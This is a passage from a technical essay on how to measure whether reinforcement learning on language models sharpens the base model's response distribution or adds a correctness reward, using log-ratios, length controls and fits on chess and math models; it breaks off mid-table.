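Sometimes the developer has not published the checkpoint before RL. If the fine-tuning data are public, one can repeat the SFT stage from the base model, ideally twice with different random seeds. The log-ratio between the two copies then roughly indicates the error from using a substitute. An early checkpoint from the RL run can also serve as the reference, but the log-ratio then leaves out the start of the run, which may account for most of the accuracy gain. If the developer trained two RL models from the same unpublished checkpoint, the difference between their log-likelihoods equals the difference between their log-ratios, so the reference is not needed. This difference compares the two runs and is informative if they had different rewards. If none of these options is available, the log-ratio from the base model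 covers all training after the base model, and there is no sound way to assign a share of it to RL.

Both checkpoints must also score the same tokens after the same prompt. The prompt should use the template from RL training, because a base model may give quite different probabilities when the template changes. The software and numerical precision should also be the same for both checkpoints. An error of 0.001 nats per token is too small to notice at any one position, but if it always has the same sign, it adds up to 4 nats over a response of 4,000 tokens.

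### Which responses to score

The obvious sources of responses to score are the two models themselves. Samples from the reference model cover responses that were likely before training, including wrong answers that RL later suppressed, but they mostly miss responses whose probability RL raised from near zero. For example, if RL raised a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.3, its log-ratio is 5.7, but 16 samples from the reference model have only a 1.6% chance of containing it. Such responses are among the best evidence for something other than sharpening, so a study that samples only from the reference model is biased toward finding sharpening.

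Samples from the RL model can instead lack wrong responses. If the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, a set of 16 samples has a 44% chance of containing no wrong response to compare with the correct ones. The samples may also cover too narrow a range of base log-likelihoods to show how the log-ratio varies with it. When Karan and Du scored responses to MATH500 problems under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those from the GRPO-trained version were heavily concentrated at the top of the likelihood range.

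An average log-ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which model generated the responses, because even its sign depends on this. The expected log-ratio over samples from the RL model is KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. Over samples from the reference model, it is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_RL), which is never positive. In the earlier four-response example, where sharpening squares the reference distribution, the two averages are +0.12 and −0.14.

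The best default is to draw equal numbers of responses from both models, record the source of each and check whether the conclusions hold for each half. The pooled set also gives estimates of averages under either model, with each response weighted by 2/(1 + exp(ρ)) for the reference model or 2/(1 + exp(−ρ)) for the RL model, where ρ is its log-ratio. These weights never exceed 2, whereas estimating an RL-model average from reference samples alone requires weights of exp(ρ), or about 22,000 for a response with a log-ratio of 10.

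Pooling still leaves out responses that are unlikely under both models, such as an unusual but correct proof. One can add solutions written by people or other models, though log-ratios on such unfamiliar text may be unreliable.

Each prompt needs several responses because removing its constant, −log Z(x), means subtracting the prompt's average from every log-ratio and every base log-likelihood. Shen and colleagues did this over all the legal moves in a chess position. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so the average has to come from the sampled ones. A prompt with n distinct responses provides n − 1 independent comparisons. After entropy collapse, 16 samples from the RL model may contain only a few that really differ.

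Skipping this step can create a false trend. Under a pure correctness reward, correct responses have smaller log-ratios on easy prompts than on hard ones, and responses to easy prompts often have higher base log-likelihoods. Pooling the prompts without centring therefore makes the log-ratio seem to fall as base likelihood rises, which looks like flattening even though the model has neither flattened nor sharpened its distribution.

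### Scoring at temperature 1 without truncation

Most software generates text from a modified distribution. A temperature τ raises each next-token distribution to the power 1/τ and renormalises it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Matsutani and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Defaults can be easy to overlook. Tomihari and Sato's "standard" samples used a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit, but their software's default top-k of 50 still applied.

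Sampling at a lower temperature or with truncation is acceptable if the aim is only to find texts to score, although averages over those texts no longer estimate a KL divergence. The scores must come from the full distribution at temperature 1. If a checkpoint is scored at temperature 1 and an identical copy at 0.6, the copy will appear to have undergone token-level sharpening with an exponent of 1.67, even though no training has taken place. Scoring two different checkpoints at 0.6 also distorts the log-ratio, because the renormalisation differs at each position and between the models. Truncation is worse, because any response containing an excluded token gets a probability of zero, which makes its log-ratio infinite or undefined.

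Two simple checks catch most of these errors. First, a checkpoint scored against itself must give a log-ratio of zero on every response. Second, with untruncated samples at temperature 1, the mean log-ratio should not be clearly negative on samples from the RL model or clearly positive on samples from the reference model. If it is, the template, the sampling settings or the scoring code is probably wrong.

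### Sharpening tokens or sharpening responses

Tomihari and Sato derive the exact difference between low-temperature sampling, which sharpens token by token, and the power distribution. Suppose the model is choosing between next tokens a and b, with probabilities p(a) and p(b). Let q_a be the distribution over everything that could follow a. Token-level sharpening gives a a weight of p(a)^α. The power distribution adds up the sharpened probabilities of all the responses that continue with a, which gives a weight of p(a)^α · Σ q_a(z)^α, where z runs over the possible continuations. The second factor depends on the Rényi entropy of the continuations,

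H_a = log(Σ q_a(z)^α) / (1 − α),

a measure of spread that equals log n when there are n equally likely continuations. The odds of a against b under the power distribution are therefore the odds under token-level sharpening multiplied by

exp((1 − α)(H_a − H_b)).

For α above 1, this factor favours the token with the more predictable continuation. Tomihari and Sato checked the formula on an artificial distribution with 64 possible next tokens and 256 continuations of each, and found pairs of tokens for which the power distribution reversed the preference.

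This can look like a reward in a token-level analysis, as the following example shows. Suppose a has probability 0.6 and leads to eight equally likely endings, while b has probability 0.4 and leads to two equally likely endings. With α = 2, token-level sharpening raises the odds of a over b from 1.5 to 2.25. The entropies of the endings are log 8 and log 2, so the power distribution multiplies these odds by a further exp(−log 4), or 1/4, which gives about 0.56.

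| Distribution | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 40% |
| Token-level sharpening, α = 2 | 69% | 31% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 36% | 64% |

Suppose that the RL model is exactly this power distribution. An analyst who looks only at the next token sees that training made b more likely than a, although it started out less likely. No positive token-level exponent can do this. Compared with token-level sharpening at α = 2, b has an unexplained advantage of log 4, or 1.39 nats, which looks like a task reward if b happens to lead to correct answers. This apparent reward disappears when the analyst scores whole responses. Under the base model, each response through b has a probability of 0.2 and each response through a has a probability of 0.075. Their log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.51, and an exponent of 2 fully explains the difference.

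The opposite mistake is possible too. If the RL model had simply lowered its temperature, the log-ratio of a whole response would be

(α − 1) · (log π_ref(y|x) + the sum of H over the positions in y),

where H is now the Rényi entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution at each position. A fit that uses base log-likelihood alone leaves out the second term, so responses that pass through many uncertain positions would seem to have earned a reward. Fortunately, this term is easy to calculate, because scoring a response already produces the full next-token distribution at every position. One can add it to the fit as a second variable. A coefficient near zero suggests sharpening of whole responses, and one equal to the coefficient on base log-likelihood suggests a temperature change.

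Correcting a token-level fit for sequence-level sharpening is much harder because it requires the entropy of all possible continuations of each token. One could sample continuations and average their probabilities raised to the power α − 1, but a few very likely continuations dominate that average, and a small sample may miss them. Whole responses are therefore the better primary unit, and token-level results can supplement them by showing where in the response the change occurred.

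A third possible unit is the final answer, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that reach it. Sampling can estimate this directly, and the log-ratio of the correct answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' accuracies. Answer-level measures can behave very differently from token-level ones. In the chess models, RL cut the entropy over moves from 1.37 to 0.71, but the entropy per reasoning token fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. Sharpening whole responses helps an answer with one very likely derivation more than an equally probable answer with many unlikely ones, for the same reason that b gained on a. It is therefore not equivalent to raising the answer probabilities to a single power and renormalizing either.

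### Length

Each extra token can only lower a response's total log-likelihood, so sharpening whole responses tends to favour short ones. Mittal and colleagues trace the collapse of likelihood-trained models toward short answers to this effect. RL on reasoning tasks often makes responses longer, so a small length effect can overwhelm the quantity of interest. Suppose two responses of 500 and 1,000 tokens both average −0.3 nats per token, giving totals of −150 and −300. An exponent of just 1.02 favours the shorter one by 3 nats, a factor of 20. If training instead rewarded the longer one by 3 nats, the fitted exponent would be 0.98, and a substantial reward would be mistaken for slight flattening. An exponent close to 1 is therefore not necessarily negligible when the fit uses totals.

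Longer responses need not be less likely in total, however, so the direction of the length effect has to be measured. On MATH500, Karan and Du report average lengths of 600 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 671 after GRPO and 679 with their power sampler. Tomihari and Sato, who used the same model and sampler, found that power sampling raised the average log-likelihood from −0.316 to −0.077 nats per token. Multiplying average length by average log-likelihood per token gives rough totals of −190 nats for ordinary samples and −52 for power samples, so the longer responses were far more likely overall.

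Dividing by length is the most common remedy. Tomihari and Sato use it in their experiments because their proofs assume responses of a fixed length, but real lengths vary. It makes responses of different lengths look comparable, but it changes the equations for sharpening and reward. Under pure sharpening, the log-ratio per token is (α − 1) times the average base log-likelihood per token, minus log Z_α(x) divided by the number of tokens. The last term now varies with length between responses to the same prompt, so centring does not remove it. The contribution of a task reward also shrinks as responses get longer. A contribution of 5 nats becomes 0.01 per token in a response of 500 tokens and 0.001 in one of 5,000. Predictable padding also raises the average log-likelihood. If a response of 500 tokens averages −0.4 and the model adds 500 routine tokens averaging −0.05, the average rises to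 −0.225 even though the total falls from −200 to −225.

Length matching avoids these problems by keeping the totals and comparing only responses to the same prompt with similar lengths, say within 10% of each other. The prompt constant still cancels, and length can no longer explain much of the difference. But matching leaves less data, and RL may have lengthened responses so much that few samples from the two models match. Matching also removes any reward that acts through length. If the RL model learned to check its work, and checking takes 1,000 extra tokens, comparing equally long responses misses part of what the model learned from the task reward.

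Adding length to the fit as another variable uses all the data, but length and total base log-likelihood are often strongly correlated. If their correlation within prompts is −0.95, the variance of the estimated exponent is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For most purposes, length-matched totals are the safest main result, with unmatched totals and per-token scores reported alongside. If the exponent is above 1 on one score and below 1 on another, length is probably driving the result, and a plot of log-ratio against length within each prompt should show this.

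Any score should include the token that ends the response, because RL may have changed when the model stops. Responses that hit the generation limit have no such token and often no final answer. These are better counted separately, because a base model that keeps generating until the limit would otherwise supply many of the longest "wrong" responses in the comparison.

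## Measuring how much of the change one exponent explains

After scoring the same responses with both checkpoints, one can fit the single sharpening exponent that best turns the reference model into the RL model, then measure how much of the change it explains. Shen and colleagues have made the fullest attempt at this, with their chess-playing models. RL sharpened their models on average, but one exponent explained only a minor part of the change.

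### Why chess makes the fit possible

Fitting a power distribution requires its normalising constant. For a model that writes prose, that constant is a sum over too many responses to compute. A chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, so we can compute the sum over them exactly.

Shen and colleagues reproduced the usual training of a reasoning model on a small scale. They pretrained models on human chess games from Lichess, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens and four tokens per move. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used RL to train the models on puzzles, using GRPO with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The models received a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. The fits below are for a 50-million-parameter model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens.

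A model's move depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the probability of a move is an average over possible reasoning traces. For each puzzle, the researchers sampled 128 traces from each model. After each trace, they computed the probability of every legal move and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. They then averaged the results over the traces. This method gives a probability even to moves the model never played.

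These are probabilities of final moves rather than whole responses. If training sharpened the distribution over whole responses by a single exponent, the probabilities of moves would not follow exactly a single exponent, and the same is true of final answers to a mathematics problem. A poor fit over moves is therefore weaker evidence against whole-response sharpening than it may seem.

### The two fits

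Let p be the reference model's distribution over the legal moves in a position, q the RL model's, and p_α the power distribution made from p. The first fit chooses one α for all positions, so as to minimise the average of

KL(q ‖ p_α) = Σ q(a) · log [q(a) / p_α(a)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The only part of this that depends on α is log Z_α − α · Σ q(a) · log p(a). It is convex in α, so there is a single minimum and a simple search will find it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best α, the sharpened policy and the RL policy have the same mean base log-probability, averaged over positions. The fitted exponent thus depends on the RL policy only through how far it has moved toward moves that the reference model already favoured.

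*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a reason to use the power family here. It describes temperature scaling as an information projection, which means that a power distribution of p is closer to p than any other distribution with the same entropy.

To score the fit, Shen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It takes the average of the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that average, and returns the mean of the two. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prefers it to the KL divergence because it is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate the total. The score is

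ExplainedSharp = 1 − (total JS divergence between q and p_α) / (total JS divergence between q and p).

A score of 1 means that the sharpened reference reproduces the RL policy, and 0 means that sharpening brings the reference no closer to that policy. Scores can be slightly negative because α minimises the KL divergence, while the score uses the JS divergence.

The second fit regresses the RL model's log-probabilities on the reference model's, after centring both. For each position and model, subtracting the mean log-probability over all legal moves removes the normalising constant. If RL had only sharpened the policy, the centred RL log-probabilities would equal α times the centred reference log-probabilities, and the points would lie on a straight line through the origin. Least squares gives the slope b and R².

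| Change | Best α | ExplainedSharp | Slope b | R² | Log-ratio variance explained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to fine-tuning | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning to RL step 50 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.68 | under 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning to RL step 100 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning to RL step 250 | 1.27 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning to RL step 500 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.4% |
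| Fine-tuning to RL step 750 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.7% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, as derived in the next part. The other columns are results from Shen and colleagues.

The global exponent rises from 1.05 to 1.35 between steps 50 and 750, with most of the increase occurring by step 250. At step 750, the best exponent removes only 17% of the JS divergence between the fine-tuned policy and the RL policy, even though the entropy over moves nearly halved during RL. Entropy fell unevenly and remained higher on harder puzzles than on easier ones.

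Fitting a separate exponent at each position shows the unevenness more clearly. At step 750 the median exponent is 1.72, and the middle half of the exponents runs from 1.14 to 2.81. The median ExplainedSharp is 0.49. It is 0.93 or higher in a quarter of positions, where the exponent reproduces nearly the whole change, and 0.08 or lower in another quarter, where the exponent reproduces almost none of it.

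The high scores need some caution, because a separate exponent for each position is very flexible. Suppose only two moves in a position have any real chance, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and RL changes these to 90% and 10%. An exponent of 5.4 reproduces this exactly, and some exponent would reproduce any other split with the same favourite, whatever caused the change. The median of 0.49 also counts every position equally, whereas the global score of 0.17 depends most on the positions that changed most. I would not expect a single number to summarise both the typical position and the positions that changed most.

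### What the regression's R² measures

The regression's R² is the share of the variation in the RL model's log-probabilities that the reference model's log-probabilities predict, not the share of the change that sharpening explains. It is highest in the RL run at step 50, where it reaches 0.68 even though the slope of 0.99 means there has been no sharpening. It is high mainly because the two models resemble each other. An exact copy of the reference model would give a slope of 1 and an R² of 1, even though there would be no change to explain.

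The relevant share is that of the variance in the log-ratio, and it follows from the published figures. Let x be the centred reference log-probability of a move and y the centred RL log-probability, in units that make the mean square of y equal to 1. The regression splits y into b·x and an error whose mean square is 1 − R². If S is the mean square of x, then b²S = R², so S = R²/b². The centred log-ratio is y − x, which equals (b − 1)·x plus the same error. The share of its variance that sharpening explains is therefore

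(b − 1)²S / ((b − 1)²S + 1 − R²).

At step 750, b = 1.13 and R² = 0.56, so S is 0.439. The sharpening term is 0.0074 and the error term is 0.44, so sharpening's share is about 2%. Anyone with the raw data can get the same number more simply by regressing the log-ratio on the centred base log-probability and taking the R².

This 2% is lower than the 17% from ExplainedSharp because the regression gives every legal move the same weight, and most legal moves are poor ones with tiny probabilities. If such a move falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million, its log-ratio is −4.6, whereas a favourite that rises from 50% to 80% has a log-ratio of only +0.47. The poor move therefore has far more effect on the regression, even though the favourite contributes far more to the JS divergence. The 17% describes the moves that the models actually play, while the 2% describes the log-ratio over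 all legal moves. The pattern is reversed in the step from pretraining to fine-tuning, where flattening explains 23% of the log-ratio variance and none of the JS divergence.

Sampling noise probably lowers the 2% as well. With 128 traces, the estimated probability of a rare move may depend on one or two of them. Random errors in x pull a regression slope toward zero, so if errors made up 10% of the variance of x, a true slope of 1.25 would appear as about 1.13. One can measure this effect by estimating the reference policy twice from separate sets of traces and regressing one estimate on the other. The slope would be 1 without noise, so any shortfall shows how much noise reduces it.

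### A pure task reward can look like sharpening

ExplainedSharp measures how much of the change an exponent can reproduce, which may exceed the amount of actual sharpening. The difference can be large, as in the earlier four-response prompt, where the log-ratio under the natural gradient depended only on correctness.

For the natural-gradient probabilities at 95% accuracy, the best α is 1.8, with an ExplainedSharp of 0.49. The regression slope is 2.3, and sharpening "explains" 50% of the log-ratio variance. The exponent accounts for this much of the change because the correct responses were also more likely on average. If the two least likely responses were correct instead, the same reward would push the fitted exponent below 1.

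A fitted exponent mixes sharpening with any part of the task reward that correlates with the base model's likelihood. In the chess data, easy puzzles where the base model already gave the correct move a high probability would raise the global exponent, while hard puzzles with an unlikely solution would lower it.

### Easy and hard puzzles

Shen and colleagues also sorted the changes by whether the correct move was among the model's three most likely moves before and after RL. They did this for five difficulty levels based on the puzzles' ratings.

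| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct move amplified | It was in the top three before and after, and gained probability |
| Rare correct move found | It had a probability below 5% and was outside the top three, then entered it |
| Wrong move amplified | The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model originally preferred gained probability and stayed in the top three |

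On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already ranked highly. On harder puzzles, RL more often found rare correct moves, but also more often amplified wrong ones. In one puzzle from the hardest level, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. By the end of RL, the correct move was the most likely, although a different wrong move still had a substantial share.

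Amplified correct moves fit either sharpening or task reward. Applying a single positive exponent to the move probabilities preserves their ranking, so it can't bring a move into the top three from outside. The rare correct moves that RL raised into the top three are therefore the clearest evidence in the chess data of something beyond an exponent. Some of these changes may be small, though. A move in fourth place with a probability of 4% has to pass only one other move, and noise from 128 traces could sometimes produce that.

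The amplified wrong moves are expected under sharpening, which makes the model's favourite move more likely even when it is wrong, whereas no wrong response gains probability at the optimum for a correctness reward. But these moves were measured on test puzzles, and 70% of the RL training puzzles came from the two easiest levels. The models rarely solved puzzles at the hardest level, so most groups of eight attempts at them would have given GRPO nothing to learn from. Much of the change on hard positions may therefore be a side effect of training on easier ones.

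Shen and colleagues caution that their category proportions are not quantitative predictions for language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary and solutions that can be checked exactly, and solving a puzzle needs no knowledge of the world.

### Partial evidence from language models

No published study appears to have run the same fit on a natural-language model trained by RLVR. The closest studies compare next-token distributions, but they either fit an exponent to a model trained another way or examine an RLVR model without fitting an exponent.

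In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained models without a checker to imitate a power distribution with α = 4, then fitted exponents to them. At each position in a text, they regressed the trained model's log-probabilities on the initial model's over the 200 most likely tokens, weighted by the initial model's probabilities, and took the median slope over positions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the median slope was 2.02 with the training version that sharpened most and 1.14 with ordinary distillation, in which the student learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities.

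The estimator correctly recovered known exponents from 1 to 4 on artificial data, but it has two limitations when used on RL models. First, its result depends on which model wrote the text. The exponent of 2.02 comes from the trained model's answers, and on the initial model's text it was only 1.21. Second, the estimator fails when the initial model is nearly certain of every token, because the log-probabilities then hardly vary and the slope is mostly noise. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the initial model's entropy on the trained models' answers was about 0.1 nats per token. The fitted exponents for all of these trained models were between 1.11 and 1.25, and the method could not distinguish the models.

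*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) fits a single exponent to the change in a model trained on its own responses, without a reward or filtering for correctness. Over 240 partial solutions, the exponent that best related Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its self-trained version was 1.104, which left an average KL divergence of 0.0462 nats per next-token distribution. In seven of the partial solutions, the most likely next token clearly differed between the two models, which no positive exponent can produce. So even training without a task reward produces some change that a token-level exponent does not explain.

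For models trained by RLVR, checking for such reversals is quick and requires no fit. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. They sampled text from the base model but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%.

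Extreme token-level sharpening would make the base model always choose its most likely token at these positions. To test whether this alone would produce the improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran a further control. They gave the base model the RL model's usual first word, "Alright", and then used the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy was 14.7%, only 1.5 points higher than with the first word alone. Most of the benefit of the later replacements therefore came from tokens that the base model ranked below its top choice.

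*Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team, reports similar reversals in Qwen2.5-32B. JS divergence between the base and RL models was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with the DAPO training recipe and at more than 98% with SimpleRL. This alone is compatible with sharpening, since an exponent hardly changes a distribution that already puts nearly all its probability on one token. But where the divergence was high, the two models had the same top token only about 30% of the time, though the RL model's top token was usually among the base model's top three.

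These reversals rule out a uniform change of temperature. A single exponent applied to the probabilities of whole responses could still explain them, because it can also reverse the order of two next tokens. Testing for such an exponent requires a fit to whole responses.

### Running the fit on sampled responses

Almost the same procedure works for multiple-choice questions as for chess. One samples, say, 128 reasoning traces per question from each model, computes the probability of every option after each trace, averages these probabilities over the traces, and runs both fits. With four options, each question provides only three independent comparisons, so the fit needs many questions and should use one exponent for all of them.

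For open-ended problems, the regression is the easier of the two fits, because the normalising constant cancels between responses to the same prompt. Pure sharpening therefore predicts the same slope for any subset of responses, including the few that one happens to have sampled. Starting from a pool of responses from both models, scored under each, the procedure is as follows:

1. Centre the log-ratios and the base log-likelihoods within each prompt.
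2. Regress the centred log-ratio on the centred base log-likelihood, through the origin, with one slope for all prompts. The slope estimates α − 1, and the R² is directly the share of log-ratio variance that sharpening explains.
3. Estimate the slope on half of the prompts and calculate the share on the other half. Resample whole prompts to get an error range, since responses to the same prompt are not independent.
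4. Fit a separate slope for each prompt to see how much the exponent varies, and compare the result with chance. With n responses to a prompt, an unrelated variable explains 1/(n − 1) of the variance on average, which is 7% for 16 responses and 33% for four.

Sampling also changes the weighting because likely responses turn up more often. Equal weights on sampled responses therefore already favour text the models would write, whereas the unweighted chess regression gave most of its weight to moves the models would hardly ever play.

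The KL fit is harder because it needs Z_α. If L is the mean base log-likelihood of the RL model's samples and K is their mean log-ratio, the share of the KL divergence that an exponent removes is

((α − 1)·L − log Z_α) / K,

and the best α is the one that makes this largest. In the four-response example the maximum is 42%. This share suits long responses better than ExplainedSharp does, because the JS divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats. If sharpening cut the KL divergence from 40 nats to 10, the JS divergence could stay close to its maximum both before and after, and ExplainedSharp would be near zero.

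Z_α is the average of π_ref(y|x)^(α−1) over samples from the reference model, but for long responses one sample usually dominates that average. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem. It extends several candidate responses one block of tokens at a time and weights each by how much the power distribution favours it. When the weights become too uneven, it drops low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. The product of the average weights from the successive stages estimates Z_α. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use this method in training, with 16 candidates and blocks of 64 tokens.

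The candidates should come from the model at temperature 1/α. With α = 4 and a temperature of 1, the log-weights of two candidates differed by about 37 nats after one block, so one candidate received all the weight and the sampler replaced the others with copies of it. This failure produces no error message. It is milder for exponents close to 1, but the differences in log-weight still build up over thousands of tokens. One check is to repeat the estimate with 16, 64 and 256 candidates and rely on the KL fit only if log Z_α stays nearly the same.

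## Comparing correct and wrong responses of equal base likelihood

A single exponent left most of the change in the chess models unexplained, but besides any effect of task reward, the unexplained part may include noise, a reward for tidy formatting, or side effects of training on other prompts. Attributing any of it to correctness requires knowing which responses are correct and comparing them with wrong responses that have the same probability under the reference model. Sharpening of whole responses changes the probabilities of two such responses by the same factor, so it cannot explain a difference between their log-ratios.

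### Two parallel lines

The comparison starts from the optimum that combines a task reward with sharpening, which Mittal and colleagues call tilted sampling. Write ℓ for a response's base log-likelihood and ρ for its log-ratio. At this optimum,

ρ = (α − 1)·ℓ + r/β − a constant for the prompt.

If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, a plot of ρ against ℓ for one prompt shows two lines of slope α − 1, with the line for correct responses 1/β above the line for wrong ones. The lines coincide under pure sharpening and are horizontal under a pure task reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the pure-reward case as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward.

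We add a reward to the earlier four-response example. Let α = 2 and exp(1/β) = 2, so that being correct doubles a response's weight. Squaring the reference probabilities gives 0.25, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. Doubling the weights of the two correct responses gives 0.5, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01, which we divide by their sum, 0.63.

| Response | Correct? | Reference probability | Probability after training | Log-ratio |
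|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.794 | +0.46 |
| B | yes | 0.2 | 0.127 | −0.45 |
| C | no | 0.2 | 0.063 | −1.15 |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.016 | −1.84 |

B and C are equally likely under the reference model, and their log-ratios differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is exactly 1/β. A and B are both correct, and their log-ratios differ by 0.92, which is α − 1 times the difference in their base log-likelihoods.

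### How simpler estimates go wrong

Suppose we ignore the labels and regress ρ on ℓ within the prompt. The estimated slope is

(α − 1) + (1/β) · Cov(r, ℓ)/Var(ℓ).

If correct responses tend to be likelier, the covariance is positive, and the regression credits part of the reward to sharpening.

Suppose instead that we ignore ℓ and subtract the mean log-ratio of the wrong responses from that of the correct ones. This gives

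1/β + (α − 1) · (mean ℓ of correct responses − mean ℓ of wrong responses),

which credits part of the sharpening to the reward. The two errors have a common source, because the covariance of a 0/1 reward with ℓ is p(1 − p) times this difference in means, where p is the share of correct responses.

A third error is to fit the sharpening exponent first and then estimate the reward from the residual. This underestimates the reward, because the first fit removes the part of it that correlates with ℓ. The gap between correct and wrong responses in the residual is only (1/β)·(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between r and ℓ. Regressing ρ on ℓ and r together avoids all three errors.

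| Estimate, with the four responses weighted equally | Exponent | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 2 | 0.69 |
| Regression on ℓ alone, then the gap in the residual | 2.43 | 0.35 |
| Difference between mean log-ratios | none | 1.50 |
| Regression on ℓ and correctness together | 2 | 0.69 |

The simple estimates of the reward range from half to more than twice its true size. If we swap the labels so that C and D are correct but keep α and β the same, the difference between mean log-ratios becomes −0.11, so a real reward for correct answers would look like a slight penalty.

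Accuracy is harder to divide between sharpening and the reward than the log-ratio is. In the example, accuracy rises from 70% to 92%. Sharpening alone raises it to 85%, which leaves 7 points for the reward, but the reward alone would raise it from 70% to 82%, or 12 points. The reward's share therefore depends on which effect we count first. The odds of a correct answer don't have this problem, because sharpening multiplies them by 2.5 and the reward by 2 in either order.

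### Running the comparison on real responses

With sampled responses to many prompts, one can centre ρ, ℓ and correctness within each prompt, then regress ρ on ℓ and correctness. The coefficient on ℓ estimates α − 1, and the coefficient on correctness estimates 1/β. Only prompts with both correct and wrong responses provide evidence about the reward, so the estimate of 1/β mostly describes prompts of medium difficulty. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response is 2 when half the group is correct and 3.3 when a tenth of it is. This alone may make the effective reward vary between prompts, so it helps to also report the estimate by difficulty level.

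Matching relies less on the lines being straight. One pairs each correct response with a wrong response to the same prompt that has nearly the same ℓ, and a similar length if possible. The difference in log-ratio within a pair is

1/β + (α − 1) · (the remaining difference in ℓ).

The remaining difference in base likelihood can matter for long responses. With an exponent of 1.05 and a pair that differs by 10 nats, sharpening contributes half a nat to the difference in ρ. Regressing the pair differences in ρ on those in ℓ removes this contribution, and the intercept is the reward gap. If the pair differences in ρ have a standard deviation of 5 nats, one pair from each of 400 prompts gives a standard error of 0.25 nats.

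Both responses in a pair should also be sampled from the same model. Suppose that, among responses sampled from the reference model with equal ℓ and equal correctness, log-ratios are normally distributed with variance σ². Sampling from the RL model instead favours responses with high log-ratios, which raises the mean log-ratio by exactly σ². If most correct responses in the pool come from the RL model and most wrong ones from the reference model, the measured gap in mean log-ratio between correct and wrong responses will be too large by nearly σ², or 4 nats if σ = 2. Comparing responses from the same model cancels this shift if the spread of log-ratios is similar for correct and wrong responses.

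One should plot the log-ratio against ℓ before trusting any of these numbers. If all the correct responses to a prompt are more likely under the base model than all the wrong ones, no pair can be matched on likelihood, and a regression can separate reward from sharpening only by extrapolating. The plot also shows whether the lines for correct and wrong responses are parallel, which can be tested by fitting a separate slope to each group. If the slopes differ, as the softmax gradient predicts, the reward gap depends on ℓ, so one should report it at a stated value of ℓ where both groups have many responses.

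A real model's responses may also scatter widely around any pair of lines. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before. After KL-regularised training with β = 0.02 from eight random base models, an average of 99.6% of outputs were valid. Yet the average total variation distance from the ideal target was 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, although there were bigram policies with an average distance of 0.36. A model can therefore get nearly the maximum reward while dividing probability among valid outputs differently from what the formula predicts.

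For error ranges, one again resamples whole prompts, repeating the matching each time.

Shuffling the correctness labels provides a further check, as long as labels move only between responses with similar ℓ. In the example, this allows only one swap, between B and C. If we shuffled labels freely among the responses to a prompt, the difference between mean log-ratios would average zero. Pure sharpening would then look like a task reward, because its real gap (0.8 in the original example) is well above zero. The restricted shuffle preserves the tendency of likely responses to be right, so sharpening produces about the same gap before and after shuffling. Only the excess over the shuffled gap is evidence of a reward.

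### How often likely responses are right

The size of these errors depends on how closely base likelihood and correctness are related within a prompt. The same relation determines whether sharpening raises accuracy, as the covariance theorem of Tomihari and Sato establishes. The proof is short. Differentiating the power distribution with respect to α gives

dπ_α(y)/dα = π_α(y) · (ℓ(y) − the mean of ℓ under π_α),

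so a small increase in α moves probability from responses with below-average ℓ to those with above-average ℓ. Multiplying by the reward and summing over responses gives

d(mean reward)/dα = Cov(r, ℓ),

with the covariance taken under π_α. The total gain from sharpening is the integral of this covariance from 1 to α.

Tomihari and Sato tested the prediction with artificial rewards. They hashed each response to a MATH500 problem to get an essentially random number, then mixed that number with the response's log-likelihood in varying proportions, some of them negative. Power sampling changed the average artificial reward roughly in proportion to its covariance with log-likelihood. The test isolates the covariance well because only the reward changes, while the model and its responses stay the same. Their control with random weights is weaker evidence, because a network that never answers correctly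 has no variation in correctness, so the covariance is zero whatever its likelihoods are.

Another of their results is a better guide to how often likely answers are right, which neither experiment measures. They sampled four responses per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy over all responses | Accuracy of the likeliest of four |
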